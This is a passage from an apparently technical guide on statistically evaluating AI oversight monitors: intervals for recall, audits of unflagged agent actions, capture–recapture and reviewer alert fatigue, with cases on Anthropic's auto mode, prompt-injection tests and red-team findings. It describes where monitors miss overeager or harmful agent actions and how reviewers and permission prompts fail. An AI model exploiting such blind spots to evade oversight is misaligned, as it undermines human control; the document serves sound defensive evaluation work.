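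The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian, so it starts from a probability distribution over possible miss rates and updates it with the data. For x misses in n failures, the interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of a Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½) distribution, which any statistics package can calculate.

| Method | Miss rate after 9 misses in 52 | Miss rate after 0 misses in 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
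| Textbook formula | 7% to 28% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 9% to 30% | 0% to 16% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 8% to 30% | 0% to 17% |
| Jeffreys | 9% to 29% | 0% to 12% |

### The rule of three

When a test finds no misses at all, a simple rule gives an upper limit. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent failures is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

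(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3.00 / n. The highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score is therefore about 3 / n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30, to caution them against reading too much into a complication rate of zero.

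An ensemble that caught all 52 failures in a test could still have a miss rate as high as 5.8%. This limit comes from the rule of three, 3 / n, where n is the number of failures tested. It is one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error on one side, so it is lower than the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which is about 3.7 / n. The one-sided limit rises to about 4.7 / n with one miss and 6.3 / n with two.

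### How the methods perform in simulations

Simulations can measure coverage directly because the researcher sets the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) did this for tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. The textbook formula uses a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% at every size.

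The Bayesian method had an advantage in that comparison because it assumed all rates were equally likely, and the simulation drew them that way. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from narrower ranges, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is a fairly harmless error.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a similar test for the software package evalstats, using 12 true rates from 2% to 98%. The test included the *bootstrap*, a popular method that draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies.

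| Method | Average coverage with 15 cases | Coverage in the worst setting tested |
|---|---:|---:|
| Textbook formula | 69.1% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 89.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.6% | 95.0% |

The bootstrap fails for the same reason as the textbook formula. If the true miss rate is 2%, a sample of 15 failures has a 74% chance of containing no misses. Every resample then also contains no misses, so the interval shrinks to zero width. The averages in the table depend on how many extreme rates the simulation includes. On small samples drawn from real benchmark results, the bootstrap did better, at 85.5%, but still fell well below Wilson's 96.1%.

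*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) found that the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below the stated level for rare events, whereas the exact interval's never does. Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is 0.0017% and the operator tests it on 10,000 harmless actions. Even one false alarm would put the lower end of the Wilson interval above the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate only when there are no false alarms, which happens 84% of the time.

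The Wilson or Jeffreys interval is a good default for recall, which operators usually measure on tens of failures. Brown and colleagues recommend either for samples of up to 40. The Clopper–Pearson interval is better for very low false-positive rates, or when someone will rely on the stated confidence level as a guarantee.

### Auto mode's 52 real actions

Auto mode missed about nine of 52 actions (17%), so the Wilson interval for its recall is 70% to 91%. Its false-positive rate is known much more precisely because the sample included 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and the interval is 0.29% to 0.54% if the calls were independent. In the running example, auto mode would therefore block 70 to 91 of the 100 daily failures, along with 2,900 to 5,400 harmless actions.

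The 6.6% miss rate that Anthropic published for the quick filter does not match a whole number of misses in 52 actions. Three misses would be 5.8%, and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same action. Averaging reduces this randomness, but not the uncertainty from testing only 52 actions. The confidence interval for the quick filter's miss rate is 2% to 16% for three misses and 3% to 18% for four.

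These intervals overlap with the 9% to 30% interval for both stages together, but the reasoning check can only remove flags, so the only uncertainty is how many misses it adds.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

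If all 720 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 3 / 720, or 0.4%. But runs of the same scenario probably tend to have the same outcome. In the extreme case where an attack either always works in a scenario or never does, nine of every ten runs add no information, and the limit rises to 3 / 72, or 4%.

For cases between these extremes, Kohli's formula for effective votes also gives an effective number of independent runs. If runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, ten of them would count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8. The 720 runs would then be worth 131 independent ones, and the limit would be 2.3%. The correlation cannot be estimated from these data, because all 720 outcomes were the same. For the same reason, the standard correction for clustered data would give an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that even when outcomes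 varied, this correction gave intervals with too little coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between scenarios achieved the right coverage. Reporting both limits, 0.4% and 4%, is a simple alternative. Test designers can avoid most of the problem by writing more scenarios and running each one fewer times.

The result also provides little evidence that auto mode itself stopped the attacks. Without it, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent runs would produce no successes about half the time.

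### One serious weakness against five

Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries to the weighted cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, compared with five in 569,000 queries to the earlier cascade. The exact 95% intervals are 0.1 to 28 weaknesses per million queries for the weighted cascade and 2.9 to 21 for the earlier one, so the first interval contains the second.

A direct comparison uses only the six findings. If the systems were equally strong, each finding would have a 198 / (198 + 569), or 26%, chance of falling in the new system's tests. One or none of the six would then fall there 51% of the time, so the observed result would be unsurprising. The data are compatible with the new system having a rate anywhere from about 80 times lower to five times higher. Even against the oldest system, which had 13 weaknesses in 695,000 queries, a result this favourable would occur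 by chance about 15% of the time.

These calculations also treat each query as an independent attempt, although a tester may spend thousands of queries refining one idea. The one weakness in the new system took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues changed the target questions and the payments to testers between some rounds, which could have affected the rates. The results therefore do not establish a ranking of the systems by weaknesses.

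### Comparing two ensembles on the same failures

An operator choosing between two ensembles should test both on the same failures. The comparison then depends only on the failures that one ensemble catches and the other misses. If the ensembles have equal recall, each of these failures is equally likely to be caught by either one. The *exact McNemar test* calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these failures did.

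Suppose that ensemble X catches 43 of 52 failures and ensemble Y catches 47. Y catches six that X misses, and X catches two that Y misses. If the ensembles were equally good, eight disagreements would split 6–2 or more unevenly 29% of the time, so this is little evidence that Y is better. A 5–0 split in either direction would happen 6.25% of the time, and a 6–0 split 3.1% of the time. The exact test therefore cannot reach the conventional 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, however many failures the ensembles agree on.

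The exact test is conservative in small samples. Arawjo recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 18% for the example. In his simulations with no true difference, the exact test produced a false positive 1.0% of the time on average and the mid-p version 1.9%, both well below the 5% allowed. The mid-p version also detected more real differences.

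Reporting an interval for the difference also helps. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of failures, then applies the textbook formula for paired differences. In the example, the interval for Y's catch rate minus X's is −4 to +19 percentage points.

In the study by Anthropic, disagreements between auto mode and the paid testers split 800–6 in auto mode's favour, which chance could not plausibly produce. The prompt-injection result is less clear than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex's Auto-review mode, fell for the attack in 42 of 720 runs (5.83%), while Claude fell for none. An exact test on scenarios would give a p-value of 6.25% if those 42 successes came from only five scenarios, but 0.2% if they came from ten. Anthropic does not report how many scenarios they came from.

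### How many failures are enough

To plan a test, an operator can turn the textbook formula around. For an expected recall r and a desired margin h on either side, the number of failures needed is roughly:

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / h²

| Expected recall | Failures for ±10 points | Failures for ±5 points |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many failures. The formula is accurate enough for planning at these sizes, but the operator should report a Wilson or Jeffreys interval afterwards. If the failures come in clusters, such as several from one incident, the test needs more failures.

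Comparing ensembles can take even more failures. If two ensembles disagree on 15% of failures, the operator would need about 115 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in recall, and about 470 for a difference of 5 points. With 52 failures, the operator can therefore rule out a very poor ensemble but can rarely tell which of two good ones has higher recall.

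An operator with too few failures for a narrow confidence interval should still publish the interval. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) concludes that in searches of large collections where relevant items are rare, intervals for recall will generally be wide, sometimes so wide that they seem unhelpful, and that this makes reporting them more important.

### How uncertainty passes into precision

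Precision depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, all of which are uncertain. Suppose the operator in the running example tests the AND rule, and it catches 28 of 50 failures and flags 20 of 100,000 harmless actions. These results match the rates calculated earlier, 56% and 0.02%. The operator believes the base rate is 1 in 10,000 but could be half or twice that. The next table varies one input at a time.

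| Input varied | Range of input | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 22% |
| Recall | 42% to 69% | 17% to 26% |
| False-positive rate | 0.013% to 0.031% | 15% to 30% |
| Base rate | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 | 12% to 36% |

Combining the three worst values gives a precision of 6%, and combining the three best gives 52%. This range is too wide, because all three estimates are unlikely to be at their worst at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly notes that combining several rule-of-three limits gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level of each limit implies.

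A better range comes from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which the inputs multiply. When they come from separate data, the variances of their logarithms add:

var(log odds) ≈ var(log b) + var(log r) + var(log f)

The standard deviations here are about 0.35 for the base rate, 0.13 for recall and 0.22 for the false-positive rate, and they combine to 0.44. This gives a 95% range for precision of 11% to 40%. Almost two thirds of the variance comes from the base rate and only 8% from recall, so collecting more failures would barely narrow the range.

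The operator can often measure precision directly, without estimating a base rate. If the reviewers read all 256 of the AND rule's alerts in one day and found 56 true ones, the Wilson interval for precision would be 17% to 27%.

Deliberately pessimistic inputs can also mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about 1 in 250,000 babies. The chance that the baby had it was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of that rate. Assuming a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result easier to dismiss, so an operator who overstates a detector's rate could end up ignoring alerts that deserve attention.

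### Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about a rate before the test. For miss rates, the convenient choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which acts like an earlier test with a misses and b catches. After x misses in n failures, the updated distribution is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Unlike a 95% confidence interval, a range covering 95% of this distribution has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

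The approach also extends easily to quantities that lack simple formulas. For the F1 score, Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of plausible values for the shares of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and calculate the score for each draw. An operator can do the same for precision, but should draw the base rate separately instead of taking it from the test set.

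The main objection is that with little data, the prior largely determines the answer. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), give nearly the same interval after nine misses in 52, but after no misses in 20 their upper 95% limits are 13% and 9%, respectively. Both priors are supposed to express ignorance, and Winkler and colleagues show that other priors intended to do so can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

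Cunningham and colleagues compare a new system with the previous cascade. The probability that the new system is better is 58% if all rates of serious weaknesses are equally likely beforehand, and 78% if all values of the rate's logarithm are equally likely.

Winkler and colleagues respond that analysts should use what they already know when choosing a prior. A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the rate is above one half, which is absurd for a serious side effect. They consider a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, compared with 1.5 per 1,000 for the old agent. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate. A prior based on the old agent's record lowers that limit to 0.11%.

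In AI oversight, earlier evidence can make a poor prior because it may come from a different kind of failure. Auto mode missed 57 of 1,000 synthetic data leaks. Someone who used that result as a prior for the miss rate on real overeager actions, then added the nine misses in 52 real actions, would get an interval of 4.9% to 7.8%. The synthetic attempts would outweigh the real actions, even though the real actions are better evidence. Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad priors so that the test results determine the interval. An operator with good reason to use a more informative prior can report the result under both, so readers can see how much of the apparent certainty comes from the data.

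## Estimating missed failures in live traffic

Reviewers can measure an ensemble's precision by reading its alerts, but they can't measure its recall this way, because the failures it missed are in traffic that nobody read. In the running example, if the detectors' errors are independent, reviewers who read all 256 of the AND rule's daily alerts would find that its precision is 22%, but they would see none of the 44 failures it missed.

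### Verification bias

Operators usually overestimate recall if they calculate it only from checked items, because people check flagged items far more often than unflagged ones. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies in which 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe 500 hypothetical patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans have a biopsy, so each cancer found among them represents ten in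 the full group of 400.

The *Begg–Greenes correction* scales up each group to its full size. Let F be the number of flagged items and U the number of unflagged ones, and let p_F and p_U be the shares of failures among the items checked in each group. Then:

recall = F × p_F / (F × p_F + U × p_U)

For the scan, this gives 66.7 / (66.7 + 50), or 57%. The correction assumes that the checked items in each group resemble the unchecked ones. If an operator checks unflagged actions mainly when a user complains, p_U will be too high and the corrected recall too low. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three tests by treating each combination of results as its own group. This suits an ensemble whose outputs determine what people review.

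The correction becomes erratic when the check finds few misses. In the cancer example, recall would be 77% with two missed cancers among the 40 biopsies, 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

Rarer failures make this worse. Suppose the operator in the running example checks all the AND rule's alerts and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions from the same day. The sample has a 96% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimated recall is 100%. If it contains one, that failure represents about 1,000 misses in the estimate, and the estimated recall is 5%. True recall is 56%, but this audit can never produce that estimate. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but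 the estimated recall averages 96%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* describes a similar upward bias in document searches.

### Where to look for misses

An operator can find more misses by auditing the actions that came closest to an alert. Under the AND rule, the obvious candidates are those that exactly one detector flagged.

| Unflagged actions audited | Actions a day | Misses among them | Misses expected in 1,000 | Chance of finding any |
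|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 999,744 | 44 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Neither detector flagged | 970,109 | 6 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Only B flagged | 19,812 | 14 | 0.7 | 51% |
| Only A flagged | 9,823 | 24 | 2.4 | 91% |
| Exactly one flagged | 29,635 | 38 | 1.3 | 72% |

Auditing the actions that exactly one detector flagged finds about 29 times as many failures per action as auditing at random. But after handling alerts, reviewers have time for only 44 more actions a day, so auditing 1,000 would take more than three weeks.

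A targeted audit also gives no information about failures that both detectors missed. There are six of these a day if the detectors' errors are independent, but about 11 if their verdicts on failures have a correlation of 0.3. An operator who ignored them would overestimate recall, and the overestimate would grow as the detectors missed more of the same failures.

### Weighting an unequal sample

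To estimate the total number of misses, the operator has to sample every group and correct for the different sampling rates. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) applies to AI models, does this by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ 1 / π_i, over the misses found

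Each miss the audit finds counts as 1/π_i misses, where π_i is the probability that the audit included item i. A miss with a 1 in 30 chance of selection, for example, counts as 30. Each miss in the traffic therefore adds one to the total on average, however unevenly the operator samples, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

Suppose the operator labels 1,000 of the actions that exactly one detector flagged and 1,000 of those that neither flagged. Each miss found in the first group counts as about 30, and each in the second as about 970. If the audit finds one miss in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 30 misses a day and a recall of 65%. If it also finds one in the second group, the estimate rises to 1,000 misses a day and recall falls to 5%. Such a find would happen by chance in about one in 160 audits, and the operator couldn't tell from the audit whether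 it was bad luck or a serious blind spot. Even finding no misses in the second group is compatible with up to 2,900 a day there, by the rule of three.

The best allocation of labels depends on whether the operator wants to find misses or count them. To find as many as possible, the operator should use all the labels on actions that only A flagged. To count them precisely, the operator can use *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. About 70% of the labels would then go to actions that neither detector flagged, almost all of which would be labeled harmless. Estimating the 44 misses with a standard error of 10 would take about 117,000 labels with this allocation, compared with 440,000 for a purely random audit. The operator would have to know the failure rate in each group beforehand.

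Poorly chosen groups make an audit less efficient but not biased. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this argument for social media, where a classifier can sort comments into groups but people decide which comments break the rules. An inaccurate classifier then only means people have to read more comments.

Operators can also vary the sampling rate within each group, favouring items that a model scores as doubtful. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this on deployed classifiers. For a model that misread 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a different set of digits, varying the sampling rate without forming groups worked better. The paper's lowest tested error rate was 0.44%,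 a hundred times the failure rate in the running example's unflagged traffic.

Using a model to choose which cases to label can produce confidence intervals that miss the true failure rate too often when the model is confidently wrong. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of fraud in 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. They labelled 2.5% of the transactions in each of 1,000 trials. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share 92% of the time with random sampling, but only 63% to 82% of the time with three methods that used a model's predictions to choose transactions.

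Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause was 39 frauds to which the model had given a probability below 1%. These frauds were unlikely to be selected, so any that were selected received a large weight. Samples that included one produced a higher estimate and a wider interval. Samples without any produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow, so the least accurate audits also appeared the most precise. An operator can limit this problem by choosing part of the sample at random, which caps the weights, but at least two of the three methods already chose half of their samples that way.

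### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Since people can label so few actions, an operator might have a strong language model label all the unflagged traffic and use human labels only to correct it. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way to do this without trusting the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a rate as:

estimate = (average machine label) − (average of machine label minus human label)

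The first average covers a large sample that only the machine has labelled. The second, called the *rectifier*, covers a small random sample that people have labelled too. If the machine overcounts failures, the rectifier subtracts the excess on average, so the result is unbiased however inaccurate the machine is. When the machine is accurate, the rectifier varies little and the confidence interval is narrow. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

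The human labels must come from a random sample, and the machine must not have learned from them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the machine and to estimate its errors makes those errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Adjusting a language model's prompt until the model agrees with the human labels would presumably do the same.

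Rarity causes a different problem. Suppose that the language model recognises 33 of the 44 misses and wrongly marks 0.01% of harmless actions, or about 100 a day. That would be an excellent detector, with a likelihood ratio of 7,500. It marks 133 actions a day, three times the true number of misses. People then label 1,000 random actions to correct it:

- There is a 90% chance that they agree with the model on all 1,000. The rectifier is zero and the estimate stays at 133.
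- If the sample contains one of the model's false alarms, the rectifier subtracts 1,000 and the estimate is −867.
- If it contains one failure that the model overlooked, the estimate is 1,133.

Many such audits would average 44 misses, but no single audit would come close to that number. The estimate also varies more than one based on human labels alone, because the model disagrees with people on 111 actions a day, while there are only 44 misses.

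A later version of the method reduces the weight on the machine labels when they are unreliable. According to Arawjo, this multiplies the effective number of human labels by:

1 / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

Here ρ is the correlation between machine and human labels, n is the number of human labels and N is the number of items. For rare failures, ρ² is almost exactly the model's precision times its recall. In the example, ρ² is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, so 1,000 human labels combined with the machine labels would be about as informative as 1,230 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends using machine labels only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a model with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

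The weight also has to be estimated from the labelled data. Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that with few labels, this version can do worse than using the human labels alone. Partly for that reason, Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. But those labels could all be for harmless actions, with no failures among them.

The operator would do better to have people check the actions that the language model marked. Reading all 133 would uncover 33 of the 44 misses. With only 44 spare reads a day, reviewers would still find about 11, whereas 44 random reads a day would find one about every 500 days. The 11 misses that the model did not mark would stay hidden, so a random audit of the unmarked actions is still necessary, although it can only rule out a large number of remaining misses.

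*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used this design to audit 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes it. They looked for conversations about suicide or self-injury in which the user received no crisis resources, such as a hotline number. A language model read each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed the ones that it flagged but Ash's own safety classifier did not. The clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 conversations about suicide or self-injury. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them, which left three failures.

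The team made two further checks for failures outside the marked conversations. For half the traffic, they had followed up 318 conversations that the language model had marked in only one or two of its four readings, and found no failures. Clinicians then read 600 random conversations without knowing how the model had judged them. Six were about suicide or self-injury. The model had marked all six, and the users had received crisis resources in every one.

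Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule of three to the 600 conversations and get an upper limit of 0.5% for failures as a share of all conversations. That limit would allow up to 100 failures in the 20,000, compared with the three they found. The evidence is much weaker for failures as a share of conversations in which the user was at risk. There were only six of these, so the 95% interval for the language model's recall runs from 54% to 100%. At-risk conversations made up about 1% of traffic, a hundred times the base rate in the running example.

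### Estimating misses from overlap

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many failures two detectors both missed, based on how many they both caught. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 to count waterfowl. The paper says the method applies to any search by two or more people.

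Suppose that detector A catches n_A failures, detector B catches n_B, and they have m in common. If their catches are independent, A should catch the same share of B's failures as of all failures. That share, m / n_B, is an estimate of A's recall, so the total number of failures is:

total = n_A × n_B / m

In the running example this gives 80 × 70 / 56 = 100, which is correct. But the operator must know which flags are true, and the two detectors together flag about 29,900 actions a day. Reviewers could label a sample of these actions, which would make the estimate less certain. When m is small, researchers often use Chapman's version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses it to estimate how many infections two reporting systems missed.

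Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers allows a test of the method, because every command in it was known to be dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 commands, the testers rejected 143, and 137 were in both groups. Someone who knew only these three numbers would estimate:

937 × 143 / 137 = 978

The true total was 1,053, so the estimate is 7% too low. The error is much larger for the number the operator wants, which is how many commands got past both auto mode and the testers. Together they stopped 943, so the estimate implies that 35 got past both, when in fact 110 did. It also puts auto mode's recall at 96% instead of 89%. The estimate is low because the testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. The usual 95% interval for the total, 947 to 1,008, excludes the true value because it accounts only for chance.

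This error usually makes the estimate too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that positive dependence between two sources makes researchers underestimate the total, and recommends at least three sources so that they can assess the dependence. The studies of shared errors found that AI detectors are usually positively dependent. A third detector helps only if it doesn't share the blind spots of the other two, because comparing what the detectors catch can't reveal a type of failure that all three always miss.

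*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how many web pages were written with AI, using a statistical model that assumes the detectors err independently. This assumption held for text written by people, but on one collection of AI-written texts, two detectors' misses had a correlation of 0.27, so the model probably underestimates how common pages written with AI are. The model leaves out a third detector, which came from the same developer as one of these two. It missed 36% of the texts that the developer's other detector missed, but only 4% of those the other detector caught.

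For an operator, capture–recapture therefore works best as a lower estimate of the number of missed failures. If even that estimate is alarming, the operator has good reason to act, but a small estimate is weak evidence that few failures went undetected.

### Planted failures

An operator can also insert known failures into the traffic and count how many the ensemble catches. This avoids searching for misses, and the operator can make the sample as large as they want. If the planted failures were typical of real ones, the operator could also use the ensemble's recall on them to estimate the total number of real failures. For example, with a recall of 56% and 56 true alerts a day, there would be 100 real failures a day.

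It is hard to make planted failures typical of real ones. If they are more blatant and the AND rule catches 75% of them, the operator would conclude that there are about 75 failures a day and 19 misses, when there are really 44 misses. The operator could also overestimate misses if the planted failures are harder to catch than real ones. Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks, designed to find its weak points, into real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 7% of them, but Anthropic says that this figure "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. The miss rate on real failures can still be higher than 7%, since auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions.

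Planted failures are more reliable for detecting changes. After Anthropic improved auto mode, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Planting failures regularly could also reveal that a detector has stopped catching them. Twenty planted attacks would have been enough to reveal the collapse of Kramár and colleagues' linear probe on very long prompts, if someone had thought to plant them in such prompts.

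### Audits of discarded documents

Lawyers face a similar problem in discovery, where each side must hand over the documents relevant to a case. A collection can contain millions of documents, so software and reviewers sort them, and the other side wants to know what they missed. The opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021) defines the "null set" as the documents that the search or review rejected, and "elusion" as the share of these that are relevant. Lawyers estimate elusion from a random sample of the null set.

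A common sample size is 2,399, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). That margin is far too wide for rare failures, because two percentage points of the unflagged traffic in the running example is 20,000 actions a day. Even if a sample of 2,399 contained no failures, there could still be 1,250 misses a day.

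Recall can also be low even when the elusion rate is low, so some courts require an estimate of recall itself. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), issued in a case brought by peanut farmers, calls for 300 random documents from those marked relevant and up to 2,500 from the rest. An expert reviews all of them in one batch without knowing which group each came from. The parties then scale the results from each sample up to its full group, as in the Begg–Greenes correction. Under the order, a recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but it also matters whether the missed documents are important or merely duplicates. An operator could likewise treat ten missed retries of one harmless mistake differently from one missed data leak.

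Sampling only what the software discarded leaves out the reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software discards the other 4 million unread. Sampling the discarded documents gives an estimate of 80,000 relevant ones, for a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. But sampling the other two groups shows that reviewers wrongly accepted 25,000 documents and wrongly rejected 300,000. The true recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

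The gap can be large in practice too. An ACEDS article reports a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave that estimated recall at 100% from a sample of discarded documents, but at 64% from a blind review of a random sample of the whole collection. Courts in the Uber and insulin-pricing lawsuits have refused to accept samples of discarded documents alone. The article's author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

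In AI oversight, the equivalent mistake is a true alert that a reviewer closes as false. If reviewers wrongly closed six of the AND rule's 56 true alerts each day, only 50 of the 100 failures would lead to any action, and an audit of unflagged traffic would not reveal the six mistakes. The audit should therefore include a sample of closed alerts, mixed in with the unflagged actions so that auditors can't tell them apart.

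## Human review and alert fatigue

When people read an ensemble's alerts, they can stop a failure only if the ensemble flags it and a reviewer then recognises it. The reviewer is therefore the last detector in an AND rule:

final recall = ensemble recall × reviewer recall

Reviewer recall is the share of flagged failures that reviewers recognise. At 90% recall, reviewers in the running example would stop about 50 of the 56 failures that the AND rule flags each day.

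*Alert fatigue* is a loose name for the way people respond less carefully as they receive more alerts, especially false ones.

### How more alerts can stop fewer failures

Suppose the operator lowers both detectors' thresholds without hiring more reviewers, so reviewers have less time for each alert. The figures below are invented to illustrate what can happen.

| Alerts a day | Failures among them | Reviewer recall | Failures stopped |
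|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 | 56 | 90% | 50 |
| 600 | 64 | 75% | 48 |
| 1,200 | 70 | 50% | 35 |

The ensemble's recall rises at each step, but the reviewers stop fewer failures. An operator who tests only the ensemble would see an improvement. Going from 256 alerts to 600 flags 14% more failures, which helps only if reviewer recall stays above 79% (90% × 56 / 64).

Reviewers who refuse to hurry will build up a backlog instead. Suppose one reviewer is always on duty and takes 4.8 minutes per alert on average, which makes 300 a day. If alerts arrive at random and reading times vary, the standard queueing formula gives the average wait before someone opens an alert:

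average wait = minutes per alert × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the arrival rate divided by capacity. The average wait is 28 minutes at 256 alerts a day, an hour and a half at 285, and about eight hours at 297. Above 300 the backlog never clears, and at 330 a day the reviewers would be a full day behind after ten days. While an alert waits, the agent either sits idle or carries on, and if it carries on, a reviewer may open the alert after the files are gone.

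### What users of coding agents approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but the figure is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of actions if one in 10,000 were a failure. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything. However, a user can reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different one.

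Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because every command it measured was dangerous. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people instead of tracking the same people as they tire. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

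Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or turned them off for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled. In those sessions, the user's recall as a reviewer is zero unless they are watching the agent anyway.

### Experiments with rare targets

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity separately from that of workload. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect.

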